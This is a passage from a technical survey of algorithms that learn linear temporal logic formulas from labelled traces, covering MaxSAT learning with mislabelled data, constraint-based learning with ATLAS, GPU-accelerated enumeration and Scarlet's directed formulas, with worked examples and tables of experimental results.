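| Neider and Gavran, decision trees | 5 to 500 | 10 | no timeouts on 192 samples, 21 seconds on average |
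| Camacho and McIlraith | 4 to 40 | mostly 25 | formulas mostly of size 3, in about 0.1 seconds |
| Arif and colleagues, SAT baseline | 50 to 1,250 | 10 | a formula within an hour in 18 of 40 tasks |
| Arif and colleagues, SYSLITE | 50 to 1,250 | 10 | a formula within an hour in 37 of 40 tasks |

Neider and Gavran generated their samples from common specification patterns by drawing random traces and labelling each by whether it satisfied the pattern. They found that one of the formulas learned from a small subset of these traces was often the pattern itself, which helps to explain why the decision trees did so well. Recorded runs of a real system may resemble one another much more than random traces do.

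They also tried the exact learner on a protocol that three computers use to choose a leader. Under some message orders, the computers commit to different leaders. Given 20 traces with this outcome and 20 without it, over twelve propositions, the learner found a formula that means "computer 1 receives no message from computer 2 until it commits to a leader". The formula has four distinct subformulas and correctly identifies how the message orders in the two sets differ. Preparing the traces took considerable manual work.

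In a test by Camacho and McIlraith, an agent shipped five orders in one of four fixed sequences, and the learner had to tell one sequence from the rest. With the same number of training traces, its accuracy was similar to that of a neural network, which reached 48% with one trace per sequence and 99.8% with ten. One learned formula classified every trace correctly without describing the sequence. It only required that the agent not ship order 5 until a certain number of stacks was available. A minimal formula contains only what is needed to separate the sample, which can be very little in a restricted environment.

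Formula size limited learning more than the number of traces did. Camacho and McIlraith tested targets up to about size 11 and found that those larger than 8 needed much more computation. Ghosh and Neider, who used learned formulas to explain the decisions of neural networks, also found larger formulas harder to learn. Their program found F(a ∧ X b), of size 5, in 16 seconds on average. When the expected formula was F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), of size 8, the program timed out after 400 seconds, and its last candidate formula classified only 57% of the test words correctly.

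Arif and colleagues compared SYSLITE with their own version of the 2018 SAT encoding, using eight security and privacy policies as targets and five sample sizes for each. SYSLITE's formula was equivalent to the target in 31 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the SAT encoding. (The 11 may be slightly too high, since for one policy their table lists more correct formulas than formulas in total.) On average SYSLITE was 60 times as fast. They then learned signatures of 11 attacks on mobile phone networks from traces of 100 steps, where SYSLITE was 28 times as fast. For one attack, the SAT baseline found nothing within an hour at any sample size. A program that learned automata handled more and longer traces than SYSLITE, but its signatures were much less accurate.

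Neider and Roy write in their 2025 survey that the SAT, automaton, syntax-guided and answer-set learners are all guaranteed to find a minimal separating formula, given enough time. They attribute the limited speed of these methods to the solvers' search techniques, which were not designed for temporal formulas. Newer programs therefore tend to search through formulas directly, often without guaranteeing minimality. Solvers remain easier to adapt to special requirements. A single extra clause can force the learned formula to begin with "always", and a MaxSAT solver can treat some constraints as optional, which helps when some traces are mislabeled.

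## MaxSAT for mislabelled traces and added preferences

An exact learner treats every label as correct. But a person can mislabel a trace by pressing the wrong button, or a faulty sensor can mark a successful run as a failure. A single wrong label can make the smallest separating formula much larger.

Suppose that cs, ccs, ccccs and cccccs are good runs of the household robot, and that ccc, in which the cup never arrives, is a bad one. The formula F s separates them and has size 2. Someone then adds the run cccs and mislabels it as bad. A separating formula now needs at least three nested X's to distinguish cccs from ccccs, because the two runs differ only in how long the robot carries the cup. F s ∧ ¬XXX s works, and means that the cup is in the sink at some step but not at step 4. It has seven distinct subformulas. If the mislabelled run had 20 steps and the sample contained a good run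 one step longer, the formula would need at least 19 X's.

The SAT-based learner may well run out of time before it reaches such a formula. Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* that Camacho and McIlraith's learner has a similar weakness, because it finds nothing if noise makes the sample inseparable at the formula size it is trying. If the same run appears twice with different labels, no formula of any size fits.

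### Allowing some errors

The standard remedy comes from Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data*. They define the loss of a formula as the share of sample traces it misclassifies, by rejecting a good trace or accepting a bad one. Given a sample and a tolerance κ between 0 and 1, the noisy learning problem is to find a smallest formula whose loss is at most κ.

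In the example, F s misclassifies one run out of six, so its loss is about 0.17. With κ = 0.2, it is the right answer because every formula of size 1 misclassifies at least two runs.

Gaglione and colleagues justify the definition with a bound on formula size. If the labels come from some reference formula, a minimal separating formula is never larger than the reference. Wrong labels remove this guarantee, and the minimal formula tends to grow as the labels become more random. But if the share of wrong labels is at most κ, the reference formula is still within the tolerance, so the smallest formula within the tolerance is no larger than the reference.

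A tolerance that is too high causes the opposite problem. With κ = 0.35, the learner would return c, which gets only two of the six runs wrong but is true of all six, so it doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones.

### Hard and soft clauses

MaxSAT is a version of SAT in which some clauses, called soft clauses, are optional. Each soft clause has a weight. The solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all the other clauses, called hard clauses, and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies.

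Gaglione and colleagues start from the SAT encoding of Neider and Gavran and change only the status of the labels:

- The clauses that describe a well-formed formula with n distinct subformulas are hard.
- The clauses that work out the truth value of each subformula at each step of each trace are hard too. Otherwise the solver could improve its score by evaluating the formula incorrectly.
- The label of each trace becomes one soft clause. For a good trace w it is holds(n, w, 1), "the whole formula is true at step 1", and for a bad trace it is the negation.

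The weights add up to 1. If all traces count equally, each of the six runs has weight 1/6, and the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses is 1 minus the loss.

As before, the learner starts at n = 1 and increases n, but it now stops when the satisfied weight reaches 1 − κ, which is 0.8 for κ = 0.2. The best formula with n = 1 is c, which reaches 0.67. With n = 2 the solver finds F s, which reaches 0.83. Since the solver minimizes the loss at every size, the first formula within the tolerance is also the smallest one.

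Any formula with n distinct subformulas satisfies the hard clauses, so the solver always returns the best formula of each size, even when its loss is too high. A learner that runs out of time at n = 6 still has the best formula with five distinct subformulas and its loss, whereas the SAT-based learner would have no formula. Neider and Roy note that almost all the other constraint-based learners could tolerate errors in the same way if their solvers support optional constraints.

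### Splitting the sample with decision trees

Large formulas still take a lot of computation to find, so Gaglione and colleagues also build decision trees. At each node, the MaxSAT learner searches for a small formula that divides the traces reasonably well, and the algorithm then repeats this on each of the two groups. It stops splitting a group when the share of good traces or the share of bad traces in it is at most κ. The tree is equivalent to a single formula with loss at most κ, but not necessarily a minimal one.

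Ordinary loss is a poor criterion for choosing splits. With one good trace and 99 bad ones, the formula "false" has a loss of only 1%, yet it puts all the traces in the same group. The algorithm therefore gives the good traces half the total weight and the bad traces the other half, which reduces the score of "false" to 0.5. A formula that misclassifies nearly every trace also scores highly, since it splits the traces just as well. The algorithm accepts a formula only if its score is at least µ, a number above 0.5 that the user chooses. Raising µ gives smaller trees but makes each split harder to find.

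### What the experiments found

Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from twelve common specification patterns. Each sample had 12 to 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. They also made a noisy copy of each sample by flipping up to 5% of its labels at random. Each learner had 900 seconds per sample. Average times include timeouts, but average formula sizes, counted in distinct subformulas, cover only the runs that finished.

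| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Time, clean | Size, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Time, noisy | Size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 36 | 293 s | 3.76 | 124 | 781 s | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 357 s | 3.47 | 130 | 801 s | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 218 s | 2.86 | 87 | 549 s | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 212 s | 2.59 | 40 | 276 s | 2.54 |
| MaxSAT trees, κ = 0.05, µ = 0.8 | 23 | 175 s | 6.77 | 85 | 544 s | 7.05 |
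| MaxSAT trees, κ = 0.05, µ = 0.6 | 7 | 75 s | 30.91 | 38 | 282 s | 56.55 |

Flipping a few labels more than tripled the number of timeouts for the SAT-based learner. MaxSAT with almost no tolerance for misclassified traces did slightly worse than SAT, because finding the best assignment is harder than finding one that satisfies every constraint. MaxSAT's advantage comes from the tolerance, which lets the learner stop at a smaller formula. When both learners returned formulas of the same size, MaxSAT was typically no faster.

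With κ = 0.05, the pattern behind each noisy sample was within the tolerance, but 87 samples timed out. Raising κ to 0.1 reduced the timeouts to 40. Some of that improvement probably comes from accepting formulas that are too simple. Nine of the twelve patterns have at least five distinct subformulas, while the learned formulas had 2.54 on average. Gaglione and colleagues report time and size, but not how often the learner recovered the pattern.

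They also adapted the method to signal temporal logic, which compares real-valued measurements with thresholds and attaches time intervals to the operators. The task was to explain the strategies that a simulated robot had learned for pushing a ball, using 150 runs of one strategy and 150 of the others. For one strategy, the learner took 37 seconds to find a formula of size 2, which misclassified 58 of the 300 runs. A formula of size 3 misclassified 47 but took 38 minutes to find. Decision trees classified all the runs of every strategy correctly within 15 minutes, which the plain MaxSAT learner could not do.

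Enumerative learners, which don't use a solver, can also handle noise. In *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), one was faster than the MaxSAT learner at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### Tolerance and the worst case

Allowing errors doesn't remove the NP-hardness. The tolerance may be zero, and the noisy problem is then the original one.

The problem also stays hard if the tolerance is fixed at, say, 5%, at least if traces can have different weights. In the reduction from hitting set to full LTL learning by Bordais and colleagues, each set to be hit is a positive trace, and there is one negative trace. We can give the negative trace half of the total weight, so that the formula has to reject it, and divide the other half equally among the sets. We then add about one dummy set for every nine real ones, each containing only a new element of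 its own, so that the tolerance is just enough to ignore as many sets as there are dummies. Ignoring a dummy saves exactly one element, and ignoring a real set saves at most one. The learner therefore can't do better than to ignore all the dummies, which leaves the original hitting set problem.

On typical samples, however, tolerating errors can shorten the search. If a short formula explains 95% of the traces and the rest are mislabelled, a tolerant learner can stop at that formula, while an exact learner has to keep searching for one that also fits the mislabelled traces.

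### Errors inside the traces

A trace can be wrong even when its label is correct, for example because a sensor missed the cup for one step. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, replace each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k recorded facts. The formula must correctly classify at least one trace in each group, except for a tolerated share of groups. A four-step run of the household robot records 12 facts, so its group grows from 13 traces at k = 1 to 79 at k = 2.

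In one test, the correct rule for a heating and cooling system was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac), which means "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". With corrupted traces and a tolerance of 0.25, the ordinary MaxSAT learner returned formulas such as X hot. The new method found G(ac → occupied) in three of four cases. This formula is closer to the correct rule, but it reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. The new method took between 6.5 and 73 seconds, compared with at most 8.2 seconds for ordinary MaxSAT.

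Much of the improvement came from a simpler change, which was to make the MaxSAT learner use certain propositions chosen by the user. When Fahim and colleagues tested this version, it returned the same formula as the new method in four of the ten tests, usually much faster.

### Constraints and preferences

Requiring certain propositions is one way for users to tell the learner what kind of formula they want. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents a much more general method and a tool for it, ATLAS. Users can state requirements and preferences about a formula's syntax in first-order logic, with expressions for a node's operands and descendants.

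Their main example is an algorithm that should prevent two processes from entering a critical section at the same time. Every run begins with process 0 at its first instruction, so a minimal formula for a good run can be just the proposition for that instruction. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help. A template of the form G(…) isn't enough either, because the learner can put another temporal operator inside it and return "process 0 is at its first instruction again and again".

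In ATLAS, the user can require a formula of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators, and ask for φ to mention the critical sections as much as possible. ATLAS then finds G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the processes are never both in their critical sections.

Preferences can have different priorities. In another example, a robot arm has the specification F green ∧ G ¬red, and new demonstrations show that it should also visit a blue region. The user asks ATLAS to keep as much of the old formula as possible and, with lower priority, to make the new one small. ATLAS returns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue.

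ATLAS describes the problem in AlloyMax, an extension of the modelling language Alloy. AlloyMax represents a relation such as "node 2 is the left operand of node 3" with one Boolean variable per possible pair and passes the result to a MaxSAT solver. The traces and requirements become hard clauses, and the preferences become soft ones. For instance, ATLAS minimizes size by adding a soft clause against each possible link between an operator and an operand. It uses the short rule for "until" and avoids the rule's circularity on loops by also requiring the right-hand operand to be true at the current step or a later one.

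Zhang and colleagues first compared ATLAS with the SAT-based learner on 485 ordinary learning problems, with a limit of 180 seconds. Including timeouts, ATLAS took 67 seconds on average and the SAT-based learner took 97. They attribute the difference to MaxSAT solvers, which can reuse information from one attempt in the next, while the SAT-based learner starts again at each formula size.

They then tested 138 problems with constraints. The SAT-based learner had to list formulas until it reached an acceptable one. They gave LTLSketcher, a tool that fills in templates, one attempt with the closest template it could express.

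| Task | Problems | ATLAS | SAT-based learner | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process algorithm | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a robot's specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakening a safety rule | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

These results show that constraints are useful, but the comparison favours ATLAS because Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate constraints that the other tools cannot express.

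A later test by another group was less favourable. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) looked for formulas of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system gives these guarantees". They used 60 specifications, mostly for hardware, each with 20 good and 20 bad traces of six steps. Within three minutes, ATLAS found formulas for 33 specifications without constraints, but for only 22 with a template requiring this form. On 60 further specifications that don't have this form, it found formulas for 18 without the template and one with it.

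The smallest formula that fits the template has seven distinct subformulas, compared with two for F x, where x is a single proposition, so ATLAS has to search among larger formulas. ATLAS also keeps its encoding for all of LTL and adds the template to it. Kouteili and colleagues instead built the temporal operators into their own SAT encoding, so the solver only had to fill in the parts without temporal operators. Their program solved all 60 specifications in the first set and 38 in the second. The template still improved the quality of the formulas ATLAS found, since many of those it found without the template were trivial, such as F x.

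ATLAS finds a minimal formula only if one exists within a node limit set by the user. It cannot tolerate wrong labels, even though it uses a MaxSAT solver, because AlloyMax doesn't give it direct control over the weights of individual clauses. Writing the constraints also requires a good knowledge of logic, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate them from English.

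## Bottom-up enumeration and its GPU version

Like the naive algorithm of Mascle and colleagues, enumerative learners test formulas in order of size, so the first one that separates the sample is minimal. To tolerate mislabelled traces, they only need to accept any formula that classifies enough of the traces correctly.

### Building on stored formulas

The learner keeps a table of each formula's truth values at every step of every trace and computes the tables of larger formulas from those of their parts. In the household robot's original sample, ccs and css are good, and ctcs and ccc are bad. With 1 for true and 0 for false, some of the tables are:

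| Formula | ccs | css | ctcs | ccc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 110 | 100 | 1010 | 111 |
| s | 001 | 011 | 0001 | 000 |
| G s | 001 | 011 | 0001 | 000 |
| c U s | 111 | 111 | 0011 | 000 |

The first digit of each entry shows whether the trace satisfies the formula. For c U s these digits are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the formula separates the sample. The learner needs the other digits to build larger formulas. For example, X φ is true at step 1 if φ is true at step 2.

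The formulas s and G s have the same table because the cup never leaves the sink in these four runs. They are observationally equivalent, meaning they agree at every position of every trace in the sample. The formulas ¬s and F c are also observationally equivalent. Replacing a formula with an equivalent one inside a larger formula doesn't change the larger formula's truth values, as in the argument behind Bordais and Neider's upper bound, so the learner keeps only the first one it finds.

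The learner is still guaranteed to find a minimal formula. Because it works in order of size, the stored formula is never larger than the one it replaces, so some minimal formula always consists entirely of stored parts. The learner may miss other minimal formulas with the same table.

With the operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨ and U, the numbers for the robot's sample are:

| Size | All formulas | Formulas built from stored ones | New tables |
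|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 75 | 67 | 13 |

If the search continued to size 4, the learner would have to test 232 formulas instead of 516.

The saving shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose we add the run csc, in which the robot takes the cup out of the sink again. At step 2, s is true but G s is false, and F c is true but ¬s is false, so the learner now has to store all four formulas. Two formulas can differ at any added step, so longer or more numerous traces make the tables larger and mean that fewer of them coincide, as Bathie and colleagues point out.

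### A whole trace in one machine word

In *LTL learning on GPUs*, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) made bottom-up enumeration much faster. Their program stores a formula's truth values on one trace as the bits of a 64-bit number, so one machine instruction can act on every step of the trace.

On the word abcab, the letter a has the row 10010. Shifting this row one place to the left gives 00100, the row for X a, because each step takes the value of the next step. The last place fills with 0, which matches the rule that X φ is false at the last step. The shift is a single instruction, and so are "not", "and" and "or".

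To compute F a, the program repeatedly shifts the row and combines the result with the unshifted row using "or":

| Operation | Row | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10010 | a holds at this step |
| "Or" with a shift of 1 | 10110 | a holds at this step or the next |
| "Or" with a shift of 2 | 11110 | a holds within four steps, counting this one |
| "Or" with a shift of 4 | 11110 | a holds within eight steps, counting this one |

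Each operation doubles the number of steps covered, so the number of operations grows with the logarithm of the trace length. Three are enough for any trace of up to eight steps, and six for up to 64. Shifting by one place each time would take 63 operations for a 64-step trace.

"Until" works in a similar way but needs two rows. For φ U ψ, one row records where φ holds throughout the next 1, 2, 4 or more steps. The other records where ψ comes true within that distance, with φ holding until then. Take the run tccccccs, in which the robot picks the cup up from the table and carries it to the sink. The rows for c and s start as 01111110 and 00000001:

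| After the shift of | c holds throughout | c U s, within the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01111100 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 01110000 | 00001111 |
| 4 | (no longer needed) | 01111111 |

The result is correct, since c U s is false only at step 1, where the cup is still on the table.

The logarithmic bound assumes that an operation on a whole row takes one unit of time. This is realistic for traces of up to 64 steps. A trace of 6,400 steps would fill 100 machine words, so each operation would take at least 100 instructions. Valizadeh and colleagues contrast their method with earlier learners, including SYSLITE, which they describe as checking the operators step by step. But SYSLITE computes "once" with an arithmetic negation followed by an "or", and the same two operations would compute F a.

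### Why this suits a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small cores, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. This saves hardware, but it works badly when different data need different instructions, because some cores then wait for others. A program that walks along a trace until ψ comes true has this problem, because it stops at a different point for each formula. The shifts avoid it because they are the same for every formula and every trace.

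The search is also easy to parallelize, because formulas of the same size don't depend on one another and the cores can build and test them at the same time. *GPU accelerated program synthesis* (Berger, Fijalkow and Valizadeh, 2025) explains that fetching data is usually a bigger obstacle than calculating. Nvidia's A100 can perform about 153 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. In enumeration, a core that has loaded φ can combine it with every stored ψ of the right size, so the program gets more use out of each formula it loads as the number of formulas grows.

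One example has seven good and seven bad traces, each with six steps and two propositions. The program built 681,601,918 formulas in about a second before it found a minimal one, of size 16.

### Giving up minimality to handle larger samples

Each run of the enumerator can handle at most 64 traces of 64 steps, though in practice it uses 63 of the 64. A table of that size takes 512 bytes, so the 16-gigabyte GPU used in the experiments could hold about 31 million. In a talk on the paper, Valizadeh and colleagues called the growth of the store of tables the main obstacle to scaling. They use two methods to get around it, and either can make the learned formula larger than necessary.

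The first method is to split the sample. The program divides the good traces into P₁ and P₂ and the bad ones into N₁ and N₂, then learns a formula φᵢⱼ for each pair Pᵢ and Nⱼ. The combination

(φ₁₁ ∧ φ₁₂) ∨ (φ₂₁ ∧ φ₂₂)

separates the whole sample, because φ₁₁ ∧ φ₁₂ is true of everything in P₁ and false of every bad trace, and φ₂₁ ∧ φ₂₂ does the same for P₂. If a part is still too large, the program splits it again.

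To avoid repetition, the program leaves out traces that it has already dealt with. For instance, φ₁₂ only needs to reject the traces in N₂ that φ₁₁ accepts, and the second half of the formula only needs to cover the traces in P₂ that the first half rejects. (The paper leaves out every trace in P₂ that satisfies φ₁₁ *or* φ₁₂, but a trace has to satisfy both for the first half to accept it.)

Suppose the program splits the robot's sample into single runs:

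1. X c separates ccs from ctcs.
2. X c is also true of ccc, so the program adds F s, which separates ccs from ccc.
3. X c ∧ F s is false of css, so the program adds X s, which separates css from both bad runs.

The result is (X c ∧ F s) ∨ X s, which has size 8 although every step used the smallest possible formula. The minimal formula, c U s, has size 3, but no single pair of runs requires an "until".

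A variant starts with a random selection of traces instead of a fixed split. If all the traces come from the same system, a formula learned from a few of them may fit the rest, and the program can stop. Otherwise it learns further formulas for the traces that the first one misclassifies and joins them in the same way. Neider and Gavran's decision trees also rely on the observation that a formula learned from a small subset may fit the other traces. In both variants, the program tries smaller parts whenever the GPU runs out of memory.

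The second method, the relaxed uniqueness check, detects duplicates by comparing hashes, which are 126-bit codes computed from the tables, rather than the tables themselves. A table of at most 126 bits serves as its own hash, so the search is exact for small samples. With larger tables, two different formulas can have the same hash, and the program then discards the second as a duplicate. Which formulas it discards is effectively random. The program still returns a separating formula, but it may not be minimal, because a discarded formula may have been part of every minimal one.

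If the program used an ideal hash to compare a trillion formulas with 31 million stored ones, the chance of even one mistaken refusal would be less than one in 10^18. A noticeable effect therefore suggests that the hash is far from ideal.

Neither method removes the limit on trace length, because splitting the sample does not shorten the traces. Valizadeh and colleagues write that industrial traces are often millions of steps long and number in the millions. Their program addresses only the number of traces.

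### What the experiments measured

Valizadeh and colleagues compared their program with Scarlet, the learner from *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. Scarlet, which runs on a CPU, supports neither U nor the negation of anything larger than a proposition, so they applied the same two restrictions to their program. They didn't test the learner of Neider and Gavran or SYSLITE directly, because Scarlet had already outperformed both.

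The GPU program ran on the existing benchmarks in 12 configurations, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per run. On average, the slowest configuration was 46 times as fast as Scarlet and the fastest 515 times. These are lower bounds, since runs in which Scarlet timed out count as 2,000 seconds. Scarlet ran out of time or memory on almost 10% of the samples, and the GPU program on none. Depending on the configuration, the GPU program's formulas were smaller than Scarlet's in 10 to 12% of cases and larger in 7 to 23%.

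Most of these samples came from trivial formulas such as F p, which the GPU program often learned in less time than the GPU took to start. The speed-ups also come from both a better algorithm and different hardware. Bathie and colleagues later ran the same kind of enumeration on a CPU as part of their learner Bolt, which comes close to the GPU program's speed on tasks that both can solve.

A second test varied the number of traces. Valizadeh and colleagues took five good and five bad random traces of two to five steps, used an exact method to find a minimal formula for them, and used that formula to label many additional traces, each 63 steps long. The minimal size stays the same because the formula fits the new traces and the original ones still exclude any smaller formula.

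| Good traces (and as many bad) | GPU program | Size | Scarlet | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 s | 12 | 1,533 s | 19 |
| 64 | 0.34 s | 12 | 5,692 s | 17 |
| 128 | 0.63 s | 20 | out of memory | – |
| 8,192 | 2.46 s | 19 | out of memory | – |
| 131,072 | 30.49 s | 19 | out of memory | – |

The claim of "at least 2048 times" as many traces comes from this result, since 131,072 is 2,048 times 64. It rests on a single series of 15 samples. The formulas also became much larger between 64 and 128 traces. Valizadeh and colleagues don't list the minimal size for each sample, so it is unclear whether splitting caused the increase.

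A third test was meant to require large formulas. Each sample had one good trace, a random one of 3 to 48 steps with two propositions. In the first version, the bad traces were all those that differed from the good trace in the truth value of one proposition at one step. In the second version, they differed in exactly two such values, which gives up to 4,560 bad traces. Scarlet solved 7% of all these samples. The GPU program solved all the samples in the first version and between 75% and 100% of those in the second.

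But its formulas were not always short. A formula that spells out the good trace has size 292 for 48 steps, and in the worst case the learned formula was about 3.5 times as large. A minimal formula can't be larger than the spelled-out one, so the learned formula was at least about 3.5 times the minimal size. Random splitting usually gave smaller formulas than fixed splitting.

Valizadeh and colleagues also measured the loss of minimality on samples with a known minimal size and up to 32 good and 32 bad traces. The learned formulas were about 0.2% larger than minimal on average. The program did not split these samples, so the figure reflects only the relaxed uniqueness checks. Up to 40% of the runs ran out of memory, and in normal use the program would have had to split those samples.

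For comparison, Valizadeh and colleagues tried a deliberately crude hash that keeps only roughly the first two steps of each trace. The formulas were then about 3 to 4% larger than necessary on most of the larger samples, but at most 26% of the runs ran out of memory. They do not explain this difference. The store probably fills more slowly because more formulas are wrongly treated as duplicates under the crude hash.

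### How much further parallel hardware can reach

Berger and colleagues say that most earlier work tried to avoid the exponential growth of the search, whereas they accept it and make each step as fast as possible. In their essay, they ask whether other tools for checking software and hardware could benefit in the same way. Their pessimistic answer is that their success may have been a fluke. LTLf is not very expressive, and many experts consider GPUs hopeless for SAT solving, which may be inherently sequential. Their optimistic answer is that nobody has proved that it is, and that researchers may have put so much effort into fast CPU programs that they neglected parallel ones.

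Even an ideal parallel search only multiplies the number of formulas a learner can test by a constant. With three letters and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, each additional node multiplies the number of possible formulas by about seven. Testing 46 times as many formulas in the same time therefore extends the search by about two nodes, testing 515 times as many extends it by about three, and testing a million times as many would extend it by about seven.

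Observational equivalence improves these figures somewhat. In the example with 681,601,918 formulas, the number of formulas grew by a factor of about 3.6 per node on average, so a thousandfold speed-up would add five nodes instead of three or four. But that sample had only 84 positions, and larger samples have fewer duplicates. On their benchmarks, Bathie and colleagues found that enumeration could not go much beyond formulas of size 8.

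A computer that is a thousand times as fast can handle about a thousand times as many traces if the formula stays the same size. This is why the GPU program could go from 64 traces of each kind to 131,072, while the same hardware lets an exact search reach formulas only a few nodes larger. Memory limits formula size in a similar way. The number of formulas grows sevenfold with each added node, so ten times as much memory holds all the formulas up to about one node larger.

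## Anytime search and Boolean set cover

Faster hardware lets an exhaustive search reach formulas only a few nodes larger, so Scarlet and Bolt avoid testing every formula. Scarlet generates only formulas of one convenient kind, while Bolt generates all formulas up to a small size. Both then combine these formulas with ∧ and ∨ to build larger ones.

### Formulas that fix an order

Ritam Raha, Rajarshi Roy, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Daniel Neider presented Scarlet in their 2022 paper *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. It is based on directed formulas, which list conditions in the order they must occur. Each condition must hold either exactly n steps or at least n steps after the previous one. For example, F(t ∧ XX s) means that the household robot's cup is on the table at some step and in the sink exactly two steps later. F(t ∧ FXX s) also allows a longer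 wait.

Each condition is a proposition, a negated proposition or several of these joined by ∧. The length of a directed formula is its number of conditions, and its width is the number of propositions in the largest condition. Both of the formulas above have length 2 and width 1. Scarlet generates formulas in order of length plus width rather than size. XXXXX s has size 6, but its length and width are both 1, so Scarlet generates it in the first round.

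For each formula and trace, Scarlet stores the steps at which the last condition can fall:

| Formula | ccs | css | ctcs | ccc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F c | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| F(c ∧ X s) | 3 | 2 | 4 | none |
| F(c ∧ FX s) | 3 | 2, 3 | 4 | none |

A trace satisfies a formula if it has at least one such step. To get from the first row to the others, Scarlet starts at the stored steps and looks up where s occurs afterwards. It doesn't need to evaluate the earlier part of the formula again. (The paper defines the entries as the steps i for which the first i steps of the trace satisfy the formula. This would include steps after the last condition, and the algorithm would then conclude that c ∧ X s is true of ccs.)

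To increase the width, Scarlet merges two formulas of the same shape, condition by condition, and keeps the steps that appear in both entries. The rule as printed can accept a false formula when there is an F between two conditions. Suppose the robot carries the cup at step 1, the tap runs only at step 2, while the cup is on the table, and the cup is in the sink at step 3. "Carrying, and later in the sink" and "tap on, and later in the sink" both end at step 3, so the rule accepts the merged formula, "carrying with the tap on, and later in the sink". This formula is false because the robot never carries the cup while the tap is on, so a program using this rule has to check such formulas again.

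Directed formulas contain no G, so Scarlet gets formulas with G by swapping the good and bad traces, running the same algorithm and negating the results. For instance, F t is true of the bad run ctcs and false of both good runs, so its negation, G ¬t, is true of the good runs and false of ctcs.

### What the fragment leaves out

An extended version of *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Formulas in Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) proves that every formula built from F, X, ∧ and ∨ is equivalent to some combination of directed formulas. The main idea is to list the possible orders of events. For example, "the robot takes the cloth, and after that it wipes the table and the sink" becomes "cloth, then table, then sink, or cloth, then sink, then table". The same holds for G in place of F, with negated directed formulas. But listing orders can make a formula much longer, since even three events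 have six possible orders.

Scarlet has no "until", and it cannot nest F and G in each other. It therefore cannot return G(t → F s) ("whenever the cup is on the table, it reaches the sink then or later"), a common kind of specification.

These gaps rarely prevent Scarlet's formulas from separating a sample, because a combination of directed formulas can always spell out the traces. But the gaps do affect the size and meaning of the resulting formula. If we add the good run cccs to the robot's original sample, c U s still separates the sample and has size 3. Without "until", F s ∧ G ¬t works but has size 6. This longer formula also rejects the run cst, in which the robot delivers the cup and someone later puts it on the table, whereas c U s accepts that run.

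### Combining formulas greedily

Scarlet's second stage searches for a combination of the generated formulas that separates the sample. Raha and colleagues called this problem Boolean subset cover, and Bathie and colleagues later called it Boolean set cover.

Scarlet scores each formula by dividing the number of traces the formula classifies correctly by roughly the square root of its size. Raha and colleagues chose the square root by experiment, so that size would not outweigh accuracy. In each round, Scarlet takes the five formulas with the highest scores and joins each to every stored formula, once with ∧ and once with ∨. For each of the five, it keeps the best result if that scores higher than the original. It stops when it finds a separating formula or when a round adds nothing.

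This rule can stop too early. Suppose a robot should visit three rooms in any order, and a sample has ten good runs and three bad ones that each miss a different room. The formula F a₁, "the robot visits room 1", classifies 11 of the 13 runs correctly and has size 2. F a₁ ∧ F a₂ classifies 12 correctly but has size 5, so its score is lower and Scarlet discards it. Scarlet therefore never reaches F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ F a₃, which would separate the sample.

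Raha and colleagues also tried building a decision tree from the formulas, as Neider and Gavran had done. A tree always succeeds if some combination of the formulas does. The greedy method lacks that guarantee, but it was faster, and the formulas from the trees were far too large to serve as explanations.

### What "anytime" promises

Scarlet alternates between the two stages. Whenever it finds a separating formula, it can return that formula immediately and then look only for smaller ones. This makes it an anytime learner, so a user who stops it early gets the best formula found so far, while an exact learner that runs out of time returns nothing.

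It is less clear how good the formula is when Scarlet finishes on its own. Bathie and colleagues describe it as minimal within the directed fragment. Raha and colleagues don't promise this, and Neider and Roy credit Scarlet only with soundness, meaning that any formula it returns separates the sample. Since the second stage tries only promising combinations, it can miss a smaller one. A finished search shows at most that no single directed formula, or negation of one, is smaller.

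Raha and colleagues also claim that Scarlet finds a separating formula whenever one exists that doesn't nest F and G. The three-room example suggests that this requires a more thorough second stage than the greedy one.

To handle mislabelled traces, Scarlet accepts a formula that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the good traces and at most a fraction ε of the bad ones. Gaglione and colleagues' MaxSAT learner instead limits the fraction misclassified among all traces, so it can accept the formula "false" when good traces are rare. Scarlet would reject that formula because "false" misclassifies all the good traces.

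### The original experiments

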